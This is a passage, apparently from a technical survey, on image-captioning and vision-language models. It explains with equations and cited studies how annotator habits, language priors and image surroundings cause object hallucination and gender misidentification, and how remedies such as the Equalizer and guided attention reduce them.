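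Annotators writing in other languages make these inferences too. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) found that Dutch and German annotators tended to describe a woman with an infant as the mother. Some guesses were much stranger, such as a German annotator's description of two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. Having five captions per image should dilute an eccentric guess like that, but not an assumption that most annotators share.

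Chen and colleagues' assumption that annotators name only what is in the picture therefore works better for objects than for facts about people. A model that correctly copies its training captions can learn to call a woman a mother or a motorcyclist a man.

### What annotators leave out

People also tend to mention what is unusual and skip what is obvious, which researchers call reporting bias. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, by Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), gives the example of a yellow Vespa scooter and yellow bananas, where annotators mention the colour of the scooter but not that of the bananas. The same habit produces phrases like "green banana" and "male nurse". "Green" therefore makes up a larger share of the colours given for bananas in captions than it would if people always gave the colour, though not necessarily a larger share than "yellow".

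Human captions also leave out whole objects. Misra and colleagues compared COCO's captions with its object labels and found that the captions mentioned the most neglected object only about half as often as it appeared. They trained a classifier to estimate separately whether something was visible and whether people would mention it. This classifier predicted the words in human captions better than one that didn't separate the two, which suggests that the omissions follow a pattern a model can learn.

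Annotators also mention race less often when they describe white people. Van Miltenburg sorted the Flickr30K photographs of babies and found ethnic or racial descriptions for five of 504 white babies, compared with three of 66 Asian babies and four of 36 Black babies. Those numbers are tiny, but COCO has a similar pattern on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2021 that its annotators mention race for 0.54% of people who appear to be Black and 0.03% of people who appear to be white.

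### Why the usual tests reward these habits

Researchers normally split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so the test images have the same skew as the training images and captions from the same kinds of annotators. Suppose a model calls everyone with a surfboard a man. If 90% of the surfers in the test set are men, the model will be right 90% of the time without using any visual information about the person. It would be right only half the time if the test set had equal numbers of men and women.

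Tang and colleagues selected 500 images of women and 500 of men from the usual test set so that most objects appeared about equally often with each. This lowered the average bias ratio from 0.65 to 0.52. On average, captioning models named the wrong gender for 7.7% of images in the original test set and 12.1% in the balanced one. Part of the increase comes from the balanced set's larger share of women, whose gender these models get wrong more often. The original test set makes that error look rarer because it includes a smaller share of women.

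The ranking of models also changed. The captioner AdapAtt had the second-lowest error rate of the eleven versions on the original images, at 5.5%, and the second-highest on the balanced set, at 15.3%. Someone who tested only on the original images could have chosen it for its low error rate.

Guesses in the test captions can also reward a model for guessing. For the blurry motorcyclist, the word "man" matches three human captions, while the more cautious "person" matches two. In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) argues that such speculation makes human captions unreliable for evaluation.

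Similarity scores also favour conventional wording. On CIDEr, one such score, a model in Vinyals and colleagues' experiments scored 99.8, while human captions scored 85.4 when compared with other people's captions for the same images. In a 2015 competition, however, human judges rated 27% of the team's captions as at least as good as a human one, compared with 64% of captions that people had written.

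Chan and colleagues think models score higher than people on these measures because five people describe a scene in five different ways, while a model can stick to the kind of description that most often matches. They note that some researchers have raised their models' scores by training on fewer captions per image, which gives the model less variety to learn.

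## How earlier words override the image

A captioning model can have good visual evidence of a jacket and still write "suit", because the earlier words of the caption may favour "suit" more strongly than the image favours "jacket". In logarithms, the Bayes' rule equation given earlier becomes a sum, the language prior plus the evidence from the image, where $c$ is again the words so far:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{suit}\mid c,I)}{p(\text{jacket}\mid c,I)} = \log\frac{p(\text{suit}\mid c)}{p(\text{jacket}\mid c)} + \log\frac{p(I\mid c,\text{suit})}{p(I\mid c,\text{jacket})}$$

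If the total is positive, "suit" is the more probable word, and if it is negative, "jacket" is.

### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose a model is captioning a photo of a man in a jacket and has written "a man in a". The earlier words alone make "suit" five times as probable as "jacket", while the image fits "jacket" three times as well as "suit". The combined odds are 5 to 3 in favour of "suit". If these are the only two candidates, "suit" has a probability of 62.5%, so greedy decoding picks it and the caption is wrong. If the image instead fits "jacket" ten times as well, the odds become 10 to 5 in favour of "jacket", and the caption is right. In natural log-odds for "suit", the earlier words contribute +1.61 in both cases, while the image contributes −1.10 in the first and −2.30 in the second.

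Even a well-trained model can make an error like this. If suits really were five times as common as jackets after those words, and the image really was that ambiguous, "suit" would be the best guess, though it would be wrong in three out of eight cases. The model is at fault if its prior doesn't match the photographs it now has to describe, or if it gives the image too little weight. Suppose suits are only twice as common as jackets in the new photographs. The same visual evidence then makes "jacket" the better choice by 3 to 2, but a model with the old 5-to-1 prior will still write "suit".

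Although the network doesn't calculate these two terms separately, researchers can estimate them by running a model once with the image and once without it. *Residual Decoding* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to express the image's contribution to a word as the difference between the two log probabilities:

$$\log p(w_t\mid c,I) - \log p(w_t\mid c) = \log\frac{p(I\mid c,w_t)}{p(I\mid c)}$$

In the first example, the image lowers the probability of "suit" from 83% to 62.5% and raises that of "jacket" from 17% to 37.5%. The caption is still wrong because "suit" remains the more likely word. A false word therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

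### How closely real models follow this rule

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open vision-language models on images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the prior by how strongly each model preferred the expected answer without the image. Then they supplied the image, with varying amounts of blur or noise, and recorded which answer each model preferred.

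With clean images, the models preferred the image-supported answer in 64% to 82% of cases. A clearer image made that answer more likely, and a stronger prior made it less likely. Both effects were reliable in ten of the eleven models, and they added together much like the two terms in the equation. In seven of the tests, the strongest blur reduced the share of image-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong.

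Vankadaru and DuTell also changed the prior directly by adding words before the statement the model had to complete. In the three models they tested this way, the answers shifted in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that earlier words can change a model's answer about the same image. But the prior and the level of blur together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the answers, too little to predict a model's answer for a particular image.

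A second experiment predicted individual answers much better. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models an image and a text passage that supported different answers to a question. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph showed a blue one. They measured each model's preference with only the passage, with only the image and with neither, and used these results to predict its preference with both:

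$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

$s$ is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer, and $\pi_0$ is the same quantity when the model has only the question. $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, and the two $\beta$ weights measure how much the model uses each. Under Bayes' rule, both weights would be 1 if the two sources are independent.

With fitted weights, this equation explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. It did considerably worse with both weights fixed at 1. A rule that followed only the more decisive source also did worse, so the models seem to combine the two sources, but not in the proportions Bayes' rule calls for. Barua and colleagues probably got better predictions than Vankadaru and DuTell because they measured the evidence in each image, whereas Vankadaru and DuTell used a blur setting,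 which is the same for every image.

A model can give images more weight and still follow the text if the text supplies more evidence. Barua and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 gave text only about two-thirds as much weight as images in a set of real-world scenes. But the text passages stated their answers outright, so they supplied nearly three times as much evidence as the images and contributed almost twice as much to the result. The study didn't vary the models' own prior beliefs, and a passage that states an answer is stronger evidence than a few words of a caption. The results therefore show how models combine text and images, but don't measure how often a language prior causes errors in captions.

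### Errors that a text-only model would also make

Rohrbach and colleagues looked for the effect of the prior in the captions themselves. They computed two scores from the comparisons described earlier with an image-only model and a text-only model.

The image-consistency score is the probability that the image-only model gives the false object. The language-consistency score is 1 divided by the word's rank in the text-only model's predictions. For the caption with broccoli and a fork, the text-only model ranked "fork" first, "spoon" second and "bowl" third. The false "fork" therefore scores 1, and a false "spoon" would have scored 1/2.

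Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of the TopDown model one at a time to see what makes a captioner more prone to such errors. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of TopDown | CIDEr | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 103.4 | 10.8% |
| An average over the image grid replaces attention | 99.7 | 14.2% |
| One ready-made image vector replaces the grid | 81.3 | 25.7% |
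| One LSTM layer instead of two | 80.2 | 25.7% |
| Image supplied only at the start | 85.1 | 23.6% |

Versions that described fewer false objects tended to make errors that matched the image-only model, while the others' errors tended to match the text-only model. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that the better versions use the image more as they write. That is a reasonable reading, but the comparison covers only five versions of one model. The two scores also can't fully separate the causes of an error, since an image-only model can learn that forks usually appear beside plates.

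The last row of the table shows that supplying the image only once lowered the hallucination rate slightly. This is surprising, because one would expect a decoder that receives the image at every step to be less likely to lose information about it. FC, which also receives the image only once, had a lower rate than LRCN in the 2018 comparison. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that a model given the image repeatedly, but without information about separate parts of it, may overfit to the visual features. Vinyals and colleagues had also found that repeating the image made overfitting easier. So overfitting can affect how a model uses the image as well as how it uses words.

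Rohrbach and colleagues tracked the FC model's errors during training and found that the early ones resembled those of the text-only model, while the later ones were closer to those of the image-only model. They infer that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the image. The cross-entropy loss probably explains this order. Learning common phrases lowers the loss quickly because they recur in thousands of captions, whereas learning to recognise a particular object helps only with the images that contain it.

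### Photographs with unfamiliar combinations

A model that has overfitted to the combinations in its training data should make more mistakes when those combinations change. One test of this uses a version of COCO from *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), which introduced the NBT captioner. The test captions in this version contain only new pairs of objects, so the model was trained on the individual objects, but what it learned about which ones go together is less useful.

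On these images, the hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown, from 10.8% to 14.1% for Att2In, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC, so all three models produced roughly a third more captions with false objects. NBT's rate fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its result isn't comparable because its object detector had trained on images from the new test set.

The models' errors also had lower consistency scores with the image-only model than on the ordinary test set, while consistency with the text-only model was similar for all of them. Rohrbach and colleagues take this as a sign that all the models rely heavily on language when the combinations are new.

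Another test left some objects out of the training data and then used the ordinary test images, which include them. The share of TopDown's captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 12.1%, and the share of all mentioned objects that were false rose from 6.0% to 9.1%. This is weaker evidence of overfitting to phrases, because a model that has never learned the word for an object may have to call it something else, even if it uses the image well. The test with new pairs avoids this problem, though its images may be harder in other ways. In both tests, most captions still had no false objects, and many of the errors would probably have occurred on familiar images too.

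More varied training data may reduce the problem. Dai and colleagues tested later captioners on COCO and on photographs of objects outside COCO's categories. VinVL Base, which was pretrained on 6.5 million image-text pairs, had a hallucination rate about twice as high on the second set. The rate for BLIP Large, which was pretrained on 129 million pairs, rose only from 8.8% to 10.5%. This shows that the large increase isn't inevitable, but it doesn't prove that more data was the reason, because the two models also differ in design and Dai and colleagues used a different list of objects for the second set.

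### Why false objects tend to come late

In the 2018 captions, false objects appeared on average as the sixth word of a nine-word caption. By that point, the decoder can use several earlier words to predict the next one. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the false objects, depending on the model, and a dining table was the most common false object for nearly every model. The word "table" often followed "sitting" or "top", as in "A pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". False sinks often came after "kitchen", and false beds after "laying".

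An accurate word can lead to a false one. When a caption describes luggage "sitting on top of a table", the luggage may well be on top of something, but once the decoder has written "sitting on top of a", a noun has to follow, and "table" is an easy guess. *Neural Baby Talk* divides the words of a caption into visual words, such as "puppy" and "cake", which the model links to a region of the image, and textual words, such as "with" and "sitting", which it draws from its language model. A textual word can therefore help determine which object the model names next.

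The contents of an image may also lead a model to mention objects the image doesn't show. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captions were more likely to mention a nonexistent laptop when the photograph showed a cat, and a nonexistent chair when it showed a dog. In a caption like "A cat sitting on top of a laptop computer", the cat is in both the image and the earlier words, and either could have led the model to add the laptop. Some nonexistent objects didn't fit the scene at all, such as a bed in a bathroom.

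False objects also come late in the longer descriptions that vision-language models write. *IKOD* (2025) found that false objects came later than correct ones in the same descriptions, by 5% to 22% of the description's length, in all eight models tested. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divided 1,500 descriptions by the model LLaVA-1.5 into separate claims. False objects made up 4.1% of the objects mentioned in the first claim, 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% in later ones.

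False objects tend to appear late in a description partly because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognise wherever they come, until later. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking models to describe the small objects first, and false objects then appeared much earlier. The pattern therefore can't be due entirely to the model losing track of the image as its description grows. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) add in *HaloProbe* that attention to the image also declines over a description for correct objects, so low attention late in a description isn't by itself a sign of a false object.

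### How one false word leads to others

A false word becomes part of the context for every later word. The human captions used in training seldom name objects that aren't there, so the decoder has little chance to learn to recover from such a mistake.

Rohrbach and colleagues measured the effect by comparing ordinary TopDown with the restricted version, which couldn't name absent objects. Both versions used greedy decoding, so their captions were identical until ordinary TopDown named a false object and the restricted version had to choose another word. The rest of the caption after that word differed in 47.3% of cases. Sometimes one false object led to another, such as a cat to a chair or a dog to a frisbee.

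The 47.3% figure shows that a false word frequently affects later wording, but not how often it makes that wording false. Replacing one noun with another often changes the rest of a sentence even when both nouns are correct, and the experiment didn't measure how often that happens.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) provides more direct evidence from newer models, which write several sentences about an image. Removing false objects from the second sentence made later sentences less likely to mention false objects and more likely to mention real ones. Correcting the third sentence had the same effect. Since the image stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the change in the earlier text.

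### Why an uncertain guess sounds certain

In the worked example, "suit" is the most likely word, with a probability of 62.5%. The caption reads "a man in a suit", just as it would at 99%, because decoding outputs the chosen word without its probability. A cautious word such as "possibly" would appear only if it had a high enough probability at that point in the sentence. The model could learn to use it for doubtful images only if the people who wrote the training captions did so.

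Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, examined the probabilities behind the words of four captioning models. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w\mid c,I)\,\log p(w\mid c,I)$$

If "suit" and "jacket" are the only candidates, a 62.5% to 37.5% split has an entropy of 0.66, and a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy can be much higher with a full vocabulary.

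False objects were more common at higher entropy in all four models. To see whether the same was true of actions, Xiao and Wang checked 400 verbs from each model by hand. For UpDn, none of the verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less were wrong, compared with 26% of those above 4. For a transformer model, the error rate rose from 3% to 44%.

Xiao and Wang's published examples, chosen to illustrate their point, include two captions with the word "cake". The word had an entropy of 0.09 in "a bride and groom cutting their wedding cake" and 5.29 in "a woman holding a cup and a cake", whose image had candles in the background that looked like cakes. The captions mention the cake equally plainly, so the wording reveals little about how uncertain the model was.

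Entropy can be high because the model assigns a lot of probability to false words, or because it splits it among several correct ones, such as "man", "person" and "skier". Only the first case risks hallucination, which helps explain why entropy is an imperfect warning sign.

Xiao and Wang also separated two kinds of uncertainty by training five copies of each model. If every copy divides its probability evenly among the same words, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the data. If each copy strongly favours a different word, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from what the models have or haven't learned. Epistemic uncertainty predicted false objects better, but its correlation with them was only 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty.

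A strong language prior can also produce an error with very little uncertainty. Suppose the prior in the suit example were 100 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and the image still favoured "jacket" by 3 to 1. The model would give "suit" a probability of 97% and be wrong. Xiao and Wang note that a very confident model can still hallucinate. Entropy is therefore less useful the more the prior outweighs the image.

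Word probabilities are only a moderately good signal of false objects in vision-language models as well. *MetaToken* (Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk, 2024) tested how well these probabilities distinguish false objects from real ones in descriptions by four models. It used AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen false object as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The probability of the object's name alone scored 67% to 74% on COCO images, and a detector that combined it with other signals reached about 90%. The most informative of these signals was how many times the description mentioned the object. Zohrabi and colleagues likewise found that descriptions usually mention a false object only once.

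*HalLoc* (2025) warns that the probabilities models give to words are often poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives a word a probability of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. If a model is right less often than that, even someone who can see the probabilities will trust the caption too much.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Most users can't see a model's word probabilities, but they can ask a vision-language model how confident it is. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested these confidence ratings with 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. The photographs were clear in one condition and blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded in the others. The small model Qwen2-VL-2B gave an average confidence of 87% to 90% in every condition. On very dark images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but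 its stated confidence was still 87%.

The word probabilities were a much better guide in most conditions, with AUROC scores usually above 90%. These are higher than the scores for object names in *MetaToken*, perhaps because a multiple-choice question has only one correct answer, while a caption can describe the same thing in several ways. But in the very dark images the score fell to 62%, which was not reliably better than chance. The other model, SmolVLM, produced a readable confidence figure in only one of five trial attempts. The study covered only two small models and one kind of photograph, and larger models may do better.

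*VL-Calibration* (2026) suggests that language priors may mask a model's uncertainty about the image, which would make its overall confidence misleading. It proposes training models to give separate confidence scores for what they see and for their reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model before and after this training by changing parts of the written reasoning that came before the scores. The confidence score for vision hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases before training and in 70% to 79% afterwards, so the training had not made the score depend more on what the model had written about the image.

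## How surroundings decide whether a person is called a man or a woman

A COCO-trained captioning model described a woman cycling with a dog as "a man riding a bike with a dog on the back". Bhargava found several such errors in the model's captions. For example, it called a woman on a boat a man and a man in a kitchen a woman. This is context-to-gender bias, in which a model predicts a person's gender from the surroundings rather than from the person.

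Bayes' rule shows how surroundings can affect the choice. Divide the image into the person, $P$, and the surroundings, $S$, and let $c$ again stand for the words so far:

$$\frac{p(\text{woman}\mid c,S,P)}{p(\text{man}\mid c,S,P)} = \frac{p(\text{woman}\mid c)}{p(\text{man}\mid c)} \times \frac{p(S\mid c,\text{woman})}{p(S\mid c,\text{man})} \times \frac{p(P\mid c,S,\text{woman})}{p(P\mid c,S,\text{man})}$$

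The three ratios on the right are the language prior, the evidence from the surroundings and the evidence from the person. In the COCO images that Burns and colleagues used, there is roughly one woman for every three men overall, but almost one for every man in kitchens. Kitchen surroundings therefore roughly triple the odds of "woman" relative to "man".

A clear view of the person should easily outweigh that. If the person is tiny, blurred or bundled up, the last ratio is close to 1, so the word depends on the prior and the surroundings.

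### How often models got gender wrong in 2018

Burns and colleagues further trained *Show and Tell*, which had already been trained on COCO, on images labelled "man" or "woman". (Other researchers often cite their paper under Hendricks, the first author of the conference version.) They checked whether each caption named the right gender, the wrong one or neither, as in "a person on a snowboard". The table compares this baseline with five attempts to improve it.

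| Version of the model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Balanced training images | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Extra weight on gender words | 60.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 87.8% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 46.0% | 24.8% | 29.1% | 61.1% | 3.5% | 35.4% |
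| Confident Loss only | 56.2% | 16.0% | 27.8% | 67.6% | 4.2% | 28.3% |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

The baseline described women as men in 34.1% of cases and men as women in 4.2%. Its overall error rate was only 12.8% because most of the test images showed men. On a test set with 500 images of women and 500 of men, the rate was 19.3%.

Besides responding to surroundings, the baseline model seems to have had a general preference for "man" that outweighed its association of kitchens with women. In kitchens, the human captions mentioned 0.95 women for each man, while the model's captions mentioned 0.59. The association alone should have led the model to mention too many women.

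### Why balancing the images did not help

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by repeating images of women until the training data had equal numbers of men and women, but the share of women whom the model called men fell only from 34.1% to 33.8%.

One reason is that equal totals of men and women don't remove the associations with particular objects. Suppose 90 of 100 surfboard images show men. Using each image of a woman three times gives 90 men and 30 women, so most surfboard images still show men. In the equation, balancing changes the language prior but not the evidence from the surroundings. Burns and colleagues add that balancing every combination of words would be extremely difficult with a large vocabulary.

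Tang and colleagues got a similar result when they further trained an attention model, Att, on 4,000 images of each gender. The error rate for women fell from 25.1% to 24.3%, but the rate for men rose from 4.4% to 7.4%. The models in both experiments had already learned from unbalanced data. The results therefore show that further training on balanced images is a poor way to correct such models, but they do not show what would happen if a model were trained only on balanced images.

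Giving gender words more weight in the loss didn't solve the problem either. When Burns and colleagues multiplied the loss for "man" and "woman" by ten, the model named the right gender more often but almost stopped using neutral words. It still described 29.8% of women as men, and its error rate for men rose to 7.0%.

### The Equalizer's two losses

Burns and colleagues' remedy, the Equalizer, adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss. It needs an outline of each person, which COCO's annotators had already drawn. The training program fills the outline with the image's average colour to make a second image, $I'$, that shows the surroundings but hides the person.

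The Appearance Confusion Loss applies to this second image. Wherever the human caption says "man" or "woman", the loss is the difference between the model's probabilities for the two words:

$$L_{AC} = \bigl|\,p(\text{woman}\mid c,I') - p(\text{man}\mid c,I')\,\bigr|$$

If the model gives "man" a probability of 0.5 and "woman" 0.1, the loss is 0.4. It falls to zero if both words have a probability of 0.3, or if both are near zero and "person" is the likely word. This teaches the model not to favour either gender when only the surroundings are visible.

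The Confident Loss applies to the original image. For a woman it is

$$L_{Con} = \frac{p(\text{man}\mid c,I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid c,I)+\epsilon}$$

and for a man the two words change places. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is about 0.4. It depends only on the balance between "man" and "woman", so the model can still give "person" a high probability. Extra weight on gender words has the opposite effect, since it penalises "person" whenever the annotator named a gender.

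The full loss, averaged over the training examples, is

$$L = L_{CE} + 10\,L_{AC} + L_{Con}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The Equalizer reduced the overall error rate from 12.8% to 7.0%, and from 19.3% to 8.1% on the balanced test set. Neither added loss achieved as low a rate alone.

Nearly all of the improvement was for women. The share of women whom the model called men fell by 21 percentage points, while the share described correctly rose by about 11 points and the share described in neutral terms by about 10. For men, the error rate rose slightly, and the share of correct captions fell from 75.1% to 59.0% as neutral wording became more common. Among captions that named a gender, the share naming the wrong one fell from 42% to 18% for women but rose from 5% to 7% for men.

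The Equalizer lowered overall caption quality slightly, with METEOR falling from 25.2 to 24.3. Later research found that it can also make other words in the caption more stereotyped.

### Whether the gender word depends on the person

A model can name the right gender for the wrong reason, for example by calling a man with a laptop "a man" because of the laptop. Burns and colleagues tested for this by finding the point in the image that most influenced the gender word and counting how often it fell on the person.

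"Women Also Snowboard" used two methods to measure how much each part of an image influenced the model's choice of "man" or "woman". Grad-CAM estimates influence from the network's internal gradients. The other method blocks out one small square of the image at a time and records how much the word's probability falls. For images of men, the Equalizer raised the share in which the most influential point was on the person from 34.3% to 45.2% with Grad-CAM, and from 40.4% to 51.1% with blocking. A random point would have been on the person less than 20% of the time. Even with the Equalizer, the most influential point was outside the person in about half of the images.

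When the point was not on the person, it was more often on an umbrella, bench or suitcase for captions about women, and on a truck, couch or pizza for captions about men.

Burns and colleagues also had the models describe test images with the people masked. Ideally, "man" and "woman" captions would then be equally common, but the Equalizer produced 1.98 "man" captions for each "woman" caption. The ratio was 2.87 with only the Appearance Confusion Loss, 3.45 with only the Confident Loss and higher still for the other versions. The surroundings may not explain all of the remaining skew, because a general preference for "man" would also raise the ratio, and a masked person's outline can still show the shape of their hair or skirt.

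### Attention and unfamiliar pairings

Tang and colleagues created two versions of COCO, called COCO-GB V1 and V2, to test this bias. V1 is the balanced test set described earlier. On average, the models they tested named the wrong gender for 16.7% of the women and 7.7% of the men.

V2 also changes the training set, so that the objects appearing with each gender differ as much as possible between training and testing. For example, a model might be trained on skateboards mainly in images of men and then tested on images of women with skateboards. The models Tang and colleagues compared on both versions did worse on V2, except for their own remedy, which did about equally well on both.

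Some models with attention had particularly high error rates for women on V1. Att and AdapAtt described 25.1% and 26.8% of women as men, compared with 14.8% and 16.8% for FC and LRCN, which have no attention. Tang and colleagues suggest that attention may make it easier for a model to learn from the surroundings.

The evidence for that is mixed. Att2In also uses attention, but its error rate for women was 16.3%. Att and AdapAtt also made fewer errors on men than FC and LRCN, about 4% compared with 10% to 11%. Much of the difference may therefore come from a stronger tendency to write "man" for everyone. TopDown and NBT, which use an object detector, described only about 9% of women as men, perhaps because the detector gives the decoder separate information about the person.

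Self-critical training, which optimises the CIDEr score, raised the error rate for women in three of the four models tested, by an average of 5.1 points. In the fourth, LRCN, the rate for women fell but the rate for men rose from 11.2% to 15.5%.

### Guiding attention towards the person

Tang and colleagues' remedy, Guided Attention Image Captioning (GAIC), doesn't require outlines of people. During training, the model first captions the image, and the program records which areas the model attended to most when it produced the gender word. It then erases those areas and trains the model to caption what remains, with "person" in place of "man" or "woman".

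Suppose the image shows a woman with a laptop. If attention for the gender word was on the woman, the erased image still shows the laptop, and "a person with a laptop" is easy to produce. If attention was on the laptop, the laptop is gone but the target caption still mentions it, so the loss is high. Training therefore favours attention to the person. In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the attention weights,

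$$I^* = I - I\odot T(\alpha), \qquad L = L_{CE}(I,w) + 0.1\,L_{CE}(I^*,w')$$

$T$ turns the weights into a mask that is close to 1 where attention is high and close to 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask point by point. $w$ is the human caption and $w'$ is its neutral version.

GAIC reduced the share of women whom Att called men from 25.1% to 16.9% and raised the share of correct captions for both women and men. Adding outlines of people in 10% of the training images reduced the error rate for women further, to 13.1%. The CIDEr score fell slightly, from 95.1 to 93.7 without the outlines and to 94.6 with them.

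Attention changed less than the error rates. The share of attention on the person rose from 23.4% before training with GAIC to 25.6% afterwards, and to 30.1% in the version with outlines. The shift in attention may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

### Whether earlier words can cause the error

Tang and colleagues argue that context-to-gender bias must come mainly from the visual side of the model. COCO-style captions average about nine words, and the gender word is on average the second. The word before it is usually "a" or "the", which fits a man or a woman equally well. The phrase "a man in a" can lead a model to add a "suit" that the image does not show, but no similar phrase comes before "man".

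A model's guess about whether a person is a man or a woman changes with the scene. Every caption that starts with "a" has the same language prior for the next word, so a difference between kitchens and ski slopes must come from the image.

But the language prior could still contribute. Because COCO's captions describe more men than women, "man" is the more likely word after "a" even without an image. That could help explain why models mislabel women as men more often than men as women. Some captions also mention the surroundings first, as in "a kitchen with a woman", so the earlier words could affect whether the model writes "man" or "woman".

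Current vision-language models usually receive text before they start the caption. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested whether this text affects the gender named in the caption. They gave six open models example images with captions before the image to be described. After eight examples showing only men, Phi-3.5-Vision named the wrong gender for 2.25% of women, compared with 0.79% after eight showing only women. For men, the error rate was 0.38% after male examples and 2.93% after female ones.

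The examples given before the caption can therefore affect the gender word, but these examples contained images as well as text. The images had some effect of their own, because the gap between the genders shrank slightly in three of the four models tested when Xiang and colleagues replaced the example photographs with synthetic images and kept the captions.

### What current models do when gender is clear

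When given no examples, the six models named the wrong gender for 0.09% to 1.78% of women and 0% to 0.47% of men in COCO photographs. These rates are far below the 34.1% for women in 2018, but the tests aren't equivalent because Xiang and colleagues used only images of one person whose gender was clear enough that the human captions agreed with a separate set of human labels.

Some models also avoid errors by rarely mentioning gender. Phi-3.5-Vision mentioned it in only 21% of its captions. When the model was shown eight randomly chosen examples whose captions all contained gender words, it mentioned gender 91% of the time, and its error rate for women rose from 0.09% to 1.63%. That rate is still low, so neutral wording explains only part of the improvement since 2018.

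Larger differences appeared when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" after a phrase such as "The doctor and". In images of two people, MiniCPM's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-Vision's was 36 points higher for men. A model with a low error rate in captions may therefore still choose the wrong pronoun.

Fashion photographs can show whether clothing leads a model to name the wrong gender. In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) asked three chatbots in Spanish to describe 25 men and 25 women, twice each. GPT-4o named the right gender for 88% of the people, the wrong one for 2% and neither for 10%. Grok's figures were 90%, 0% and 10%. Copilot's were 44%, 6% and 50%, even though its prompt referred to "the man or woman" in the image.

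Only four people had clothes or an appearance that the researchers considered typical of the other gender. GPT-4o and Copilot each misidentified the gender of one and used neutral wording for the other three. Grok identified one correctly and used neutral wording for the rest. The models used neutral wording much more often for these photographs than for the others, but four images are too few for a reliable comparison.

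### What current models do when gender is hidden

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations, showing people whose gender was impossible to tell. They asked four open models what the person was doing. Three almost always used gender-neutral wording. The fourth, LLaVA, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners men.

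When asked "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?", all four models answered "male" for most occupations. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the models, alongside the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
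| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

The guesses vary with the occupation, but a general tendency towards "man" often outweighs the stereotype that hairdressers and babysitters are women, just as it outweighed the association between women and kitchens in the 2018 baseline. Tests with real photographs of nurses and construction workers gave similar results. Forcing a model to guess is artificial, though, and most of these models didn't mention gender in ordinary descriptions.

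Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors. At each layer, they compared the vector for a small patch of the image with a balanced list of male and female words, and found the 20 closest words. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{female words} - \text{male words}}{20}$$

so a patch whose closest words are 15 female and 5 male scores 0.5. In images of florists and hairdressers, the strongest patches leaned towards female words in the middle layers, but this lean largely disappeared before the output. For firefighters, the lean towards male words lasted to the end. When the researchers added a female direction to the vectors in the middle layers, a "male" guess became "female", while a random change of the same kind had no such effect. This suggests that the vectors influence the guess and don't merely reflect it.

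Clothing colour affected these scores too. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the lean towards male words, and dressing a nurse in pink scrubs instead of blue more than doubled the lean towards female words.

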